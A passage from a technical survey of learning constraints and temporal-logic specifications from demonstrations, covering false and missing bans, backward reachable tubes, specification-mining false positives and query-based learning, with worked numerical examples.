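where R(ξ) is the total reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. A ban removes every trajectory that breaks it, which makes Z smaller. If p is the probability that a trajectory would have broken the ban, every remaining trajectory becomes 1/(1 − p) times as likely. N demonstrations that all respect the ban therefore become 1/(1 − p)ᴺ times as likely. This is the size principle again, with each trajectory weighted by its reward.

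The best ban is thus the one that removes the most probability without excluding a demonstration. If any combination of bans is allowed, the best choice is to forbid every state-action pair that the demonstrations do not contain. Scobee and Sastry avoid this result by considering only bans on a single state, action or feature of the environment, and adding them greedily:

1. For each possible ban, compute the share of trajectories that would break it, given the bans so far.
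2. Ignore any ban that a demonstration breaks, and choose the one with the largest share.
3. Measure how much closer this ban brings the predicted trajectories to the demonstrated ones, using Kullback–Leibler divergence.
4. If the improvement is above a threshold, keep the ban and repeat. Otherwise stop.

Two bans chosen greedily remove at least 75% of the probability that the best pair would remove, and the guarantee falls to about 63% after many steps. But it only concerns how much behaviour the bans exclude, so it does not protect against false bans.

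Adding a ban that no demonstration breaks gives an improvement of −ln(1 − p), where p is the share of expected trajectories that would break it. With the stopping threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used, the method accepts any such ban that more than about 9.5% of expected trajectories would break. This cutoff does not depend on the number of demonstrations. Suppose that 20% of deliveries would pass through the storeroom if the robot were free to enter. The method will then ban the storeroom after a single delivery that avoids it. If the robot is in fact free to enter, the chance of this false ban is 80% after one delivery, 33% after five, and about 1% after twenty.

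Scobee and Sastry chose this rule because the probability of a whole set of demonstrations changes with the size of the set, but that change is also why a larger set is better evidence. Under a rule that set a minimum value for 1/(1 − p)ᴺ, a ban on a rarely used room would need more demonstrations than a ban on a busy corridor.

They measured the false positive rate, the share of chosen bans that were not real, in a nine-by-nine grid where an agent moved from one corner to another. They averaged over ten sets of runs for each combination of threshold and number of demonstrations. Lowering the threshold raised the rate, and adding demonstrations reduced it. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the rate was high even though the predicted trajectories matched the demonstrated ones very closely, so a close match to the data does not show that the bans are real.

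The formula for the threshold explains much of this pattern. A harmless state that 9.5% of trajectories would visit has a 0.37 probability of staying unvisited in ten demonstrations and a 0.00005 probability in a hundred. With a lower threshold, the method also considers states that trajectories rarely visit, which are more likely to stay unvisited by chance.

In one test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The reward came from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The method detected the obstacle, but it also banned three squares of open floor. It did not ban some of the obstacle's squares, because the other bans already made visits to them unlikely. A lower threshold could have added these squares, at the risk of more false bans elsewhere.

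McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, used maximum causal entropy to extend the method to environments with random outcomes. They tested it on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid where the agent slipped on one move in ten. The first five constraints it chose were real, but the sixth was a false one at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered. The benefit of each new constraint dropped after the fourth, so a user who stopped there would have missed the fifth.

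All these methods depend on the assumed reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* explains that different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, so most methods take the reward as known. Any preference of the demonstrator that this reward leaves out may then look like a constraint. If a courier avoids a noisy corridor and the reward covers only distance, the method can explain the detour only by inferring that the corridor is banned.

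A test for spurious constraints has to measure what a robot can still achieve. Counting violations does not reveal them, since a robot that never moves commits none. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to recognise forbidden state-action pairs, with a penalty that encouraged it to forbid as few as possible. They compared it with two simpler methods, using the constraints each had learned to train new simulated robots. With the simpler methods, the new robots committed no violations but earned less reward than a robot trained without any constraints. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the simpler methods forbade too much.

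### Bans that cover more than the danger

An inferred constraint can be too wide even with perfect data. Suppose a ramp leads down to the forbidden storeroom, and the heavy robot used for the demonstrations cannot stop once it is on the ramp, so it avoids both the ramp and the storeroom. No set of acceptable runs by this robot can show whether the ramp itself is forbidden, because every run that enters the ramp ends in the storeroom.

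*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. The failure set is the set of states in which the robot has already broken the constraint. The backward reachable tube is the larger set of states from which the robot can no longer guarantee that it will avoid failure, allowing for disturbances such as wind. An expert who avoids the failure set must also avoid the tube, so banning the rest of the tube as well does not change the expert's best behaviour.

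Their proof that the learner recovers the tube compares two agents. The unconstrained learner behaves randomly enough to visit every state. The expert also varies its behaviour, so it visits every state outside the tube but none inside it. The best classifier for telling them apart assigns each state the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's. This value is infinite for exactly the states the expert never visits, which make up the whole tube.

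Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle. One version could change its speed and direction quickly, and the other had less than half as much control. They calculated each version's tube directly and compared it with a constraint learned from about 200 demonstrations with varied starting points and goals. In both cases, the learned constraint resembled the tube, and the less agile car had the larger tube. They attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space that the demonstrations did not cover well. A learned constraint may therefore combine places that were dangerous for the demonstrator with places that no demonstration happened to cross.

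For the robot that gave the demonstrations, the wider ban costs nothing. It becomes a spurious constraint when another robot uses it.

| Robot that gave the demonstrations | Robot that uses the constraint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| very agile | less agile | no unnecessary caution, because the very agile robot's tube is just the failure set |
| less agile | more agile | avoids states that it could handle safely |
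| moderately agile | least agile | also avoids too much, because it has to keep its own safe distance from a ban that is already too wide |

In the ramp example, suppose a lighter robot with good brakes takes over the deliveries. Using a lift halfway down the ramp would save time, but the learned ban prevents the robot from going there. If the recipient is upstairs and there is no other lift, the robot cannot complete the delivery. Qadri and colleagues also note that a transferred constraint may leave no workable policy.

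Anwar and colleagues report that a constraint they learned from a simulated four-legged robot did transfer, both to a robot of a different shape and to a copy of the original with two disabled legs. The constraint was an invisible wall, and for the robot of a different shape they learned it from position alone, without speed or posture. If a robot can stop close to a wall, its tube is hardly larger than the wall itself, so this success does not contradict the later result. It also does not show that constraints will transfer to robots for which momentum matters.

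For future work, Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that every one of these constraints forbids. The storeroom would stay forbidden, but the ramp would no longer be forbidden once one robot had used it safely. They also suggest learning constraints from features that mean the same thing for every robot, such as "in the storeroom", instead of from the full physical state.

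### False rules in software

Programs also do many things in the same order without needing to. Code often adds an item to a list before checking whether the list is empty, and a miner can report this order as a rule. Such errors are common because there are so many possible rules. With 100 different events, the template "every x is followed by a y" has 9,900 versions. If 1% of these hold by accident and ten are real, the miner returns 109 rules, 99 of them false. Minimum values for support and confidence remove rare or unreliable patterns, but an accidental pattern that occurs in every run passes both.

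Measured false positive rates are as high as this illustration suggests. Le Goues and Weimer, in *Specification Mining with Few False Positives*, report rates of 90–99% for earlier techniques for inferring specifications. They argue that these techniques produced so many false positives because they gave equal weight to every aspect of a program's behaviour. Their own approach, when set to minimise false positives, reduced the rate to 5%.

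Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues later measured how well such rules help programmers find bugs. In *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs during Runtime Verification?*, they monitored 182 handwritten specifications and 17 mined ones while running the tests of 200 open-source projects. They inspected 652 violations of the handwritten specifications and a random sample of 200 violations of the mined ones. About 83% of the handwritten group and 98% of the mined group were false alarms. The exercise was still useful, since developers fixed or accepted 76 of the 95 bugs the researchers reported.

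The 98% is a share of violations, whereas Le Goues and Weimer counted rules. One false rule that programs break a thousand times can produce nearly all the alarms, even if the other sixteen rules are correct. The figure for handwritten specifications shows that people also write rules that working programs break harmlessly, so mining is not the only source of false alarms, though the mined rules did worse.

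### Checking a suspected constraint

An obvious test is to infer the formula from some of the demonstrations and try it on the rest. If the formula rejects an acceptable unseen run, it is too strict. For the air-combat missions, Shah and colleagues inferred each objective from 80% of the successful missions, then tested the formula on the remaining successes and all the failures.

Holding demonstrations back helps some learners more than others. If a learner discards every clause that a demonstration breaks, holding runs back gives no extra protection from coincidences, because a false clause has to hold in all n runs either way. It does give an estimate of how often the formula will reject acceptable work, though the estimate is rough with few runs. If the formula accepts all 20 held-out runs, the true rejection rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. A learner that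 tolerates exceptions benefits more, since it can keep a false clause such as "fork before spoon" that then fails on the held-out runs.

Counting the runs in which each clause could have failed is often more informative than counting all the demonstrations. For an ordering, these are the runs that include both subtasks. For a ban on the storeroom, they are the runs in which the storeroom would have been an attractive route.

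The more candidate clauses there are, the more demonstrations it takes to rule out coincidence. Eight pieces of tableware form 28 pairs, so if the ordering is random, the expected number of pairs that appear in the same order in all n demonstrations is 28 × 2¹⁻ⁿ. It takes 11 demonstrations that include every piece to bring this number below 0.05, compared with 6 for a single pair chosen in advance. A 5% cutoff applied to each clause separately, like the one Cuellar and colleagues used for packing rules, will let more false clauses through as the list of candidates grows.

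These calculations assume independent demonstrations, which is doubtful when the same person gives several. Suppose six people each always set the table in their own order, and these orders are unrelated. All six then agree on the order of a given pair with probability 1/32. Over 28 pairs, the expected number of spurious orderings is 0.88, whether the six people set 71 tables or 7,000. With twelve people, it falls to 0.01.

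Holding out all of one person's demonstrations is therefore better than holding out demonstrations at random, because a random split puts everyone's habits in both the training and held-out sets. Exceptions should also be grouped by person. If all four exceptions to "fork before spoon" came from one participant, who set about twelve tables, that person ignored the supposed rule a third of the time. If four people each broke it once, the exceptions would look more like occasional slips.

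Adding demonstrators does not help if they all learned the same convention. If a restaurant trains its staff to place the fork first, every recording may show that order, but the recordings will not show whether customers care about it. Demonstrations by people trained elsewhere would be more informative, provided that someone who knows the task judges the results acceptable.

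## How real constraints and goals are lost

Held-out demonstrations can reveal a false constraint, because a formula that is too strict will eventually reject an acceptable run, but they cannot reveal a missing one. If the storeroom is off limits but the learner has inferred only F delivered, the formula will accept every held-out run, because competent demonstrators avoid the storeroom in those runs too. A dropped requirement can be detected in other ways, which depend on how the learner lost it.

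### No proposition for the rule

A learner cannot infer a rule that its propositions cannot express. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) describe a person who pushes on a robot's arm because they want it to carry cups close to the table. The robot does not measure distance to the table, so it treats the push as evidence about something it does measure.

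Their method measures how well any available hypothesis about what the person wants explains their behaviour. It assumes that the person chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(−βC), where C is the action's cost under a hypothesis and β measures how closely the person follows that hypothesis. Most methods fix β in advance, but this one estimates it together with the hypothesis. If two actions differ in cost by 1, someone who picks the lower-cost one 95% of the time has a β of about 2.9, and someone who picks each equally often has a β of 0. If β is low under every hypothesis, none of them explains the behaviour, and the robot probably lacks a feature that matters to the person.

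Bobu and colleagues warn that this sign can fail. If the person's behaviour fits one of the available hypotheses fairly well, the missing feature looks like slight noise. This happens more often when the robot has many hypotheses.

Labelled runs can give a clearer sign that a proposition is missing. Suppose the robot makes two deliveries with the same trace, {charged}, {charged}, {charged, delivered}, and the recipient rejects the second because the robot carried the parcel upside down. Every formula has the same truth value on both runs, so either a label is wrong or a proposition is missing.

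### A rule outside the candidates

If every accepted trace differs from every rejected one, some LTLf formula separates the two groups. So if a learner finds no formula that fits, either its class of formulas is too narrow or a trace is mislabeled. A learner given only accepted traces gets no such warning, because a weaker formula usually fits.

A size limit can have this effect. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use the example of a robot that must deliver each object before it picks up another:

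G (pickup → X (¬pickup U deliver)).

By their measure, which counts ¬pickup as one symbol, this formula has size 7. A learner with a limit of 6 can still express G (pickup → X F deliver), which requires a delivery after every pickup but lets the robot collect a second object first. Every correct demonstration also satisfies this weaker formula, so the learner loses the ban on a second pickup without any sign of a poor fit. Roy and Huang prove that their learner identifies the true formula, but only if that formula is in the class it searches and it compares all the candidates. Raising the limit and searching again can reveal the problem, since a different result means the old limit was affecting the search.

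Lists of templates cause similar losses. The miner in *Adversarial Specification Mining* (2021) uses six templates, each of which relates two events, as in "a is never followed by b". None of them can state that a single event must never happen. *ILCL* (2025) builds formulas piece by piece with a genetic algorithm instead of using predefined templates. That removes one cause of loss, but it also lets more formulas fit the demonstrations by coincidence.

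### One careless run

Many learners discard a clause as soon as one demonstration breaks it. The miner in *Adversarial Specification Mining* keeps only rules with a confidence of 100%, and Scobee and Sastry's method never bans anything that a demonstrator did. Suppose demonstrators enter the forbidden storeroom by mistake on 2% of runs. The chance of losing the ban is 10% with five demonstrations, 64% with fifty and 98% with two hundred. Adding demonstrations is the usual way to eliminate clauses that hold only by coincidence, but it also makes losing a real constraint more likely.

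How much a learner loses also depends on how it represents a ban. In Scobee and Sastry's method, a ban on a feature covers every state and action with that feature, so one demonstrated step onto a green tile rules out the ban on green tiles altogether. If the candidates are bans on individual squares, the same step rules out only the ban on that square.

The maximum-entropy score of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tolerates exceptions, but how many it tolerates depends on how easy the rule is to obey by chance. Suppose a random agent delivers the parcel on 2% of its runs, while all 50 demonstrations deliver it and 49 of them also avoid the storeroom. If half of all random deliveries pass through the storeroom, the formula that requires delivery and bans the storeroom is still ahead of the formula that only requires delivery, by tens of billions to one. If only 1% of random deliveries pass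 through it, the formula without the ban is ahead by about 4,000 to 1.

This kind of loss shows up as a discarded clause that all but one or two runs satisfy. A learner can list such clauses next to its result, and the demonstrator can then check whether the exceptions were mistakes.

### A simpler formula that scores better

Methods that prefer small formulas leave out any condition that isn't needed to fit the examples. Two tests by Fahim and colleagues show that damaged recordings make this worse. In one, the true rule was G (p → G q), which requires q to hold from the moment p occurs until the end. From traces with at most one wrong truth value each, their method returned G (p → q), which requires q only at the steps where p holds. In the other, the true rule was G ¬p, which forbids p at every step. The existing learner they used for comparison returned G p, which requires p at every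 step. Their own method returned ¬p, which has no temporal operator and so restricts only the first step. A result without a temporal operator is itself a reason to suspect that part of a rule is missing.

Probability-based scores can also favour formulas that leave out requirements. In the waypoint task with a fixed order, Shah and colleagues found that the complexity-independent likelihood, which gives every formula that fits the demonstrations the same score, favoured formulas with a high prior probability. These tended to be simple and uninformative. As they added demonstrations, the number of different formulas in the posterior fell with the complexity-based likelihood but not with the complexity-independent one.

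Their prior shows how much this can lose. It includes each ban on approaching a threat with probability 0.8, and any number of demonstrations that avoid all five threats leaves that probability unchanged. The probability that a formula contains all five bans is therefore 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the other 67% goes to formulas that omit at least one. A user who takes only the most probable formula gets all five bans, but would get none if the inclusion probability were 0.4.

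The forest prior lost requirements in a different way. In the same task, it still had not recovered all the true orderings after 30 demonstrations. Although Shah and colleagues describe this prior as biased towards longer chains, the settings they print favour formulas with few orderings. For four subtasks, those settings make a formula with no orderings 63,000 times as probable as the true sequence before any demonstrations. But the true sequence contains six ordering clauses, so each demonstration should multiply its odds relative to that formula by 2⁶, or 64, and three demonstrations should be enough to make the true sequence more probable.

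The prior alone therefore does not explain the result. If the program multiplied in the prior once per demonstration, as the printed formula does, each demonstration would multiply the odds of the true sequence by 64/63,000, and more data would make the sequence less probable. The sampler may also have stopped too early. Restarting the sampler from the suspected true formula would help to tell these explanations apart, because it should stay near that formula if it had only failed to find it before.

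### The trigger never occurred

A conditional goal, such as leaving the building after an alarm, is also easily lost, because demonstrations without an alarm satisfy both this rule and the opposite rule of staying inside after an alarm. The sign of this problem is a proposition, such as "the alarm is sounding", that is false at every step of every demonstration.

Bacchiani's conditional vacuity score is a finer measure. For a required response, such as evacuating, it is the share of successful runs that would still have satisfied the formula if that response had been impossible. A score of 1 means no successful run depended on the response. Bacchiani devised the score for trained agents, but one can also compute it from demonstrations for every conditional rule considered, including those the learner rejected. Rules with a score of 1 need new demonstrations in which the trigger occurs, such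 as a fire drill.

### Rules that nobody was tempted to break

The hardest losses to notice involve unconditional rules that the demonstrators obeyed without effort. Suppose the storeroom really is forbidden but lies far from the usual routes, so that 99% of random runs that reach the recipient avoid it anyway. Under the maximum-entropy likelihood, each demonstration multiplies the odds for the ban by 1/0.99, or about 1.01. Starting from even odds, the number of demonstrations n needed to reach 20 to 1 satisfies

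(1/0.99)ⁿ = 20, so n = ln 20 / −ln 0.99 = 2.996 / 0.01005 ≈ 298.

The learner therefore needs 299 demonstrations that all obey the ban. The complexity-based likelihood of Shah and colleagues, which applies the size principle by counting clauses, doubles the odds with each demonstration, so they pass 20 to 1 after only five (2⁵ = 32).

| Share of random deliveries that would break the ban | Runs to reach 20 to 1, maximum entropy | Runs to reach 20 to 1, counting clauses | Runs before Scobee and Sastry's method adds the ban |
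|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 10% | 29 | 5 | 1 |
| 1% | 299 | 5 | never |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5 | never |

The last column uses their stopping threshold of 0.1 and assumes that the share in the first column applies to the reward-seeking trajectories expected under their method. With that threshold, the method cannot infer a ban that only 1% of those trajectories would break, however many demonstrations there are.

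This happened in their own grid world, where agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The method missed a real constraint against moving diagonally up and to the left, even with 100 demonstrations, because agents heading right would rarely make that move anyway. The omission did no harm there, but the move would often be useful if the goal were in the top-left corner, and the learned constraints would not forbid it.

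Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, can learn a constraint only if breaking it would have lowered the demonstrator's cost. They assume that the cost function is known and that each demonstration is close to the lowest-cost permitted run, so any run with a clearly lower cost must break an unknown constraint. Their method samples such runs, divides the space into cells and labels each cell safe or unsafe, so that every demonstration crosses only safe cells and every lower-cost run crosses at least one unsafe cell.

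Suppose the robot takes a 12-metre route although an 8-metre shortcut leads through the loading bay and the storeroom. At least one of the two must be forbidden, but this run does not show which. A later demonstration through the loading bay would show that it is the storeroom. If no shortcut had passed through the storeroom, the runs would give no evidence that it is forbidden, however many of them avoided it. Chou and colleagues can guarantee the recovery of only part of the forbidden region.

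### One threshold, two errors

A learner can recover more of these untested rules by accepting weaker evidence, but it then also accepts more false ones. Suppose it has 100 demonstrations, uses the maximum-entropy likelihood, starts from even odds for each ban and adds a ban once the odds reach a chosen threshold. Suppose too that a demonstrator who was free to enter a room would enter it as often as a random agent would.

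| Odds required | Real bans it will miss | Greatest chance of adding a given false ban |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | those that fewer than 0.7% of random deliveries would break | 50% |
| 20 to 1 | those that fewer than 3.0% would break | 5% |
| 1,000 to 1 | those that fewer than 6.7% would break | 0.1% |

No threshold improves both columns at once, but more demonstrations help. With 1,000 demonstrations and a threshold of 20 to 1, the learner misses a real ban only if fewer than 0.3% of random deliveries would break it, and the chance that it infers a given false ban is still at most 5%.

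The choice of demonstrator model has a similar effect. If an efficient courier never enters a dead-end storeroom, the maximum-entropy likelihood is higher with a ban on entering it, whether or not the ban exists. Chou and colleagues' method would miss a real ban, because entering the dead end would only have lengthened the journey. Lowering the threshold is reasonable if a person will review each added clause, because they can delete a false ban but cannot correct a rule that the learner never showed them.

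### The lava and the missing charging tile

When a learner represents a ban only as a penalty, the ban may not hold after the environment changes. In a grid world, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues learned a reward that depended on three features: lava, recharging tiles and whether the agent was wet. With a discount factor of 0.69, this reward kept the agent off the lava, but it stopped doing so when they removed the recharging tile in the top-left corner.

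As an invented example, suppose recharging gives a reward of 1, touching lava gives a reward of −0.2, and a reward received after k steps is multiplied by 0.69ᵏ.

| Route | Value at a discount factor of 0.69 | Value at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| safe tile 4 steps away (later removed) | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| tile 4 steps away, touching lava at step 2 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| safe tile 10 steps away | 0.02 | 0.90 |

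While the nearby safe tile exists, it is the best choice under both discount factors, so the agent's behaviour does not reveal any problem. Once that tile is gone, the agent with a discount factor of 0.69 crosses the lava to avoid a long detour, while the agent with a factor of 0.99 takes the detour.

The formula H ¬red, which means that the agent has never touched lava, rules out this exchange whatever the discount factor. A planner that follows the formula will take the long detour or, if there is no safe route, report that the task is impossible.

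However, the robot started the experiment with H ¬red ∧ P yellow, meaning "avoid lava and recharge", so it did not infer that rule from demonstrations. The experiment therefore shows that a Boolean ban still applies when the layout changes, but not that five demonstrations are enough to infer the ban.

If a learner had found P yellow and missed H ¬red, the robot could have done worse than it did with the learned reward. The reward at least penalized lava, but P yellow does not, so a planner looking for the shortest satisfying run would cross lava to save a single step. In a layout where the shortest route is safe, this robot would look just like one that had also learned H ¬red.

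### Looking for a missing rule

Asking an expert to read the formula is a weak check. *STL* (2023) concludes from the available tests on people that temporal logic specifications are not inherently easy for humans to interpret, and that formal methods specialists are overconfident about how interpretable they are. A missing clause is probably even harder to notice, because the reader has nothing on the page to question. Showing people behaviour rather than the formula helps.

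A program can generate runs that the formula permits but no demonstrator has produced, and a person who knows the task can judge them. Choosing these runs at random is inefficient. By the same arithmetic as before, the person must agree with the formula on all of 299 random runs to give 95% confidence that the two disagree on less than 1% of such runs. Even then, the test can still miss a rule that random behaviour seldom breaks.

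Small changes to real demonstrations are more useful. The program can insert a visit to the storeroom, swap two subtasks or leave out the charging, and keep each altered run that the formula still accepts. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* discusses a related technique from verification, coverage estimation, which examines how much of a system's behaviour a specification depends on. If the formula accepts a delivery by way of the storeroom and the expert rejects it, the formula is missing a requirement, but this one rejection does not show whether the storeroom is always forbidden or only while the robot is carrying a parcel.

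The altered runs must also be physically possible. Roy and Huang's learner can restrict its traces to those a given environment allows, so people judge only feasible runs. Showing the expert a simulation is better than showing a list of propositions, because the expert may then object to something no proposition records, such as an upside-down parcel.

Another check is to plan with the inferred formula in changed environments. The most informative changes make it advantageous to break a possible rule, as removing the recharging tile did. For the delivery robot, one could close the main corridor in a simulator so that the shortest remaining route leads through the storeroom. For Scobee and Sastry's grid, one could move the goal to the top-left corner. *ILCL* reports success with such a change: constraints learned from demonstrations of an insertion task also worked when the hole was tilted.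 A tilted hole tests only the rules that the tilt makes harder to keep, so several different changes are better than one.

Experts can also list the task's rules before they see the formula or each other's lists. They should use ordinary language, since participants in the packing study by Cuellar and colleagues often left out intended rules when they had to write them formally. Someone then formalizes each rule and uses software to check whether the inferred formula implies it. If the formula does not imply a rule, a simulated demonstrator who obeys that rule can produce as many runs as the real demonstrators did. If the learner usually fails to recover the rule from those runs, its absence from the inferred formula is no evidence against it.

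Comparing two experts' lists of rules gives a rough estimate of how many rules both left out. Suppose one expert lists 10 rules and another lists 8, with 5 in common. The second expert found half of the first expert's rules, and so perhaps half of all the rules. That suggests a total of about 16, of which the two lists together cover 13, leaving about 3 missing. The estimate will be too low if both experts take the same things for granted, which is likely if they trained together.

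## Resolving the ambiguity with queries, and acting while it remains

Someone who knows the delivery task can usually settle what the storeroom's absence from the demonstrations means by judging two otherwise faultless runs. The entry question is whether a run that visits the storeroom is acceptable, and the omission question is whether a finished run that never visits it is.

| Reading | Run with a visit | Finished run without a visit | Unfinished run without a visit |
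|---|---|---|---|
| r is forbidden | rejected | accepted | fine so far |
| r is a goal | accepted | rejected | fine so far |
| r does not matter | accepted | accepted | fine so far |

The last column shows why the omission question fails on a truncated run. Under all three readings, the person can only say that nothing has gone wrong yet, so the answer cannot distinguish a goal from indifference. The entry question still works, because visiting a forbidden room is a violation however the run continues. To fix the omission question, the asker has to add that the robot will now stop and that nothing else will happen.

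If the five recorded deliveries are complete, the demonstrator has already answered the question about omission, and one judgement about a visit is enough to answer the other. If the recordings were cut short, both questions are still open.

A person who rejects both runs has ruled out all three readings. The task may require a visit at a particular time, such as after the delivery, and the run with the visit may have made it at the wrong time. Accepting both runs does not show that visits never matter. A visit may be harmless when the robot is empty-handed but forbidden when it is carrying a parcel, or the task may require one only when a parcel is damaged. Testing each such condition requires another pair of runs in which the condition holds, so when there are many events, a person or program has to choose which runs to show.

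### Queries that separate two formulas

Roy and Huang automate this choice. Their learner keeps a version space, which is the set of all LTLf formulas within limits on size and nesting that agree with every label so far. One of the smallest serves as the first hypothesis. The learner then repeats these steps:

1. Take another formula from the version space, called a rival.
2. Search for a trace that the hypothesis and the rival judge differently. If none exists, they mean the same thing, so discard the rival.
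3. Ask the teacher whether the trace is acceptable.
4. Delete every formula that disagrees with the answer. If the hypothesis is among them, the rival replaces it.

The process ends when no remaining rival differs from the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is F delivered and the rival is F delivered ∧ G ¬storeroom. The trace {storeroom}, {delivered} satisfies the hypothesis but not the rival, so showing it to the teacher amounts to asking whether entering the storeroom is allowed. Nobody had to list the storeroom beforehand as a possible danger or goal.

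To find a separating trace, the program uses formula progression, which rewrites a formula after each step into what the rest of the run must satisfy. For example, after {storeroom}, G ¬storeroom becomes false and F delivered is unchanged. The program explores longer and longer traces until it finds one that satisfies only one of the formulas.

Teachers can also give hints by picking a type of fault, such as "something required is missing", or by stating a partial requirement, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". In the pickup-and-delivery example, the learner needed 16 labelled traces with that hint and 20 without it.

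Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target formulas. Twenty allowed any sequence of events, and 16 belonged to simulated environments, including an office and a taxi. The learner started with ten labelled traces. When it compared all rival formulas, it found one equivalent to the target in every run. It needed an average of 6.2 further queries for the unrestricted targets and 2.5 in the environments. The second figure may be too low, because it is the average total of 12.5 minus the initial ten, and some runs recorded only five labelled traces altogether.

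The learner was much less reliable when it compared its hypothesis with only three rivals in each round. It often stopped because all three were rewordings of the hypothesis, although other rivals would have led to a query. Depending on how it ranked the rivals, it succeeded in 64 to 100 of 100 unrestricted runs and 40 to 64 of 80 environment runs. Random testing rarely exposed the failures in the environments, where 60 tests per formula caught 3 of 135 wrong results. The wrong formulas that went undetected after 300 tests disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of random runs.

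Correct hints about the type of fault reduced the number of labelled traces by 10% for unrestricted targets and 16% in environments when the learner used them to narrow the search. Incorrect hints used the same way lowered success to 74 of 100 and 43 of 80 runs. They did no such harm when the learner used hints only to decide which rivals to try first, so this use is safer when the teacher may be wrong.

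All these answers came from a program that knew the target formula and made no mistakes. A person who mislabels 2% of traces has a 28% chance of mislabelling at least one of 16, and one wrong label permanently removes the true formula from the version space. People may also read a trace as unfinished, but the learner interprets every label under LTLf, so a teacher who accepts a trace because it is "fine so far" can eliminate a real goal. The tests also supplied each hint as a formula and set the size limit one above the target's size, which a real user would not know. Roy and Huang plan a study with people and noisy labels.

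A learner that asks only about feasible runs cannot distinguish between formulas that accept the same ones. In the taxi environment, it may return either "reach the destination" or "pick up the passenger, then reach the destination", because *reach the destination* records a completed drop-off, which requires a pickup first. The difference could matter in an environment where a passenger may already be on board at the start.

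### Queries that a robot performs

A robot can perform a run it is unsure about and ask the teacher whether it is acceptable, instead of showing a trace on a screen. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* combines such queries with the Bayesian template of global, eventual and ordering clauses. After two demonstrations, the learner can estimate the probability that the teacher will accept any given run. The robot performs a run whose probability of acceptance is closest to one half, because the teacher's answer is then hardest to predict.

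In a small example, one formula has probability 0.7 and requires the robot to place a bowl and never place a fork. The other has probability 0.3 and also requires the robot to place a plate before the bowl. Placing the plate and then the bowl satisfies both formulas, and placing the fork violates both, so the robot would learn nothing from either run. Placing only the bowl has a 0.7 chance of approval, and the verdict would show whether the plate is required.

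In simulations with up to five waypoints and five threats, the learner received two demonstrations and then one to six further runs, which were chosen queries, queries made of random actions, or extra demonstrations. There were 200 trials for each number of further runs. Chosen queries gave the highest median similarity to the true specification, and their advantage grew with the number of runs. With extra demonstrations, the learner was about as confident as with chosen queries but less accurate. According to the study, this is because repeating the same demonstration raises the probability of an over-constrained formula.

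The same overconfidence can delay the query that would correct it. With the 4-to-1 prior for the storeroom ban and the likelihood that counts clauses, the predicted chance that the teacher will accept a visit is 1 in 17 after two deliveries and 1 in 129 after five. The learner will therefore prefer almost any other query, even though nobody has said anything about the storeroom yet. It helps to ask early and to use a likelihood that accounts for whether the demonstrator had any reason to enter the storeroom.

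In a user study, 27 people tested the method on a real robot. Each gave two demonstrations, judged three queries and watched three test runs. Twenty-one of them taught the robot to place five objects, with the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order. The other six taught a task in which the dinner plate and bowl were required, the knife and fork were optional, and the small plate was forbidden. A participant who laid the fork in only one of the two demonstrations would have shown that it was allowed but not required. The small plate could not appear in a correct demonstration, so the demonstrations left open whether it was forbidden or optional.

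None of the test runs set the table incorrectly. The median similarity between the learner's beliefs and the true specification was 0.83, and the most probable formula was exactly right for 14 of the 21 participants and 2 of the 6. Six people are too few to show how well the method separates optional objects from required ones, and the test runs cannot show it either, because a robot that wrongly treated the fork as required would still set an acceptable table. The study also had no comparison group that gave only demonstrations.

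Performing queries can be risky in ways that setting a dinner table is not. To ask whether a room is forbidden, the robot has to enter it, and the method selects runs with about an even chance of being unacceptable. When a violation could do damage, it is better to use a simulation or ask the question in words.

### What labelled failures add

Labelled failures can supply the same information as queries, but nobody has chosen them to separate particular formulas. Shah and colleagues used labelled failures in their air-combat study. Each of the 24 simulated exercises involved 18 friendly aircraft: eight escorts, eight that suppressed air defences and two that attacked a ground target. An expert acting as mission commander judged whether the aircraft had achieved air superiority, destroyed the target in time and kept their losses to 25% or less.

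Shah and colleagues inferred a formula for each objective from 18 exercises, predicted the verdicts on the other six, and repeated this until every exercise had a prediction. The table gives the F1 scores with the sets-of-chains prior. The numbers of correct predictions follow from these scores if they weight each verdict by its frequency.

| Objective | F1 score on held-out exercises | Correct predictions out of 24 | Correct if one always gives the commoner verdict |
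|---|---|---|---|
| Air superiority | 0.674 | 16 | 16 |
| Target destroyed in time | 0.712 | 17 | 16 |
| Losses of 25% or less | 0.877 | 21 | 15 |

The recurrent neural networks used for comparison scored 0.533, 0.533 and 0.481, exactly what they would have scored by always giving the more common verdict. The formulas did clearly better on the third objective. On the other two, they were right about as often as a constant guess, though they did recognise some cases of the rarer verdict. The formulas had scored over 0.9 for these two objectives on the exercises used to infer them, but did not do as well on new missions.

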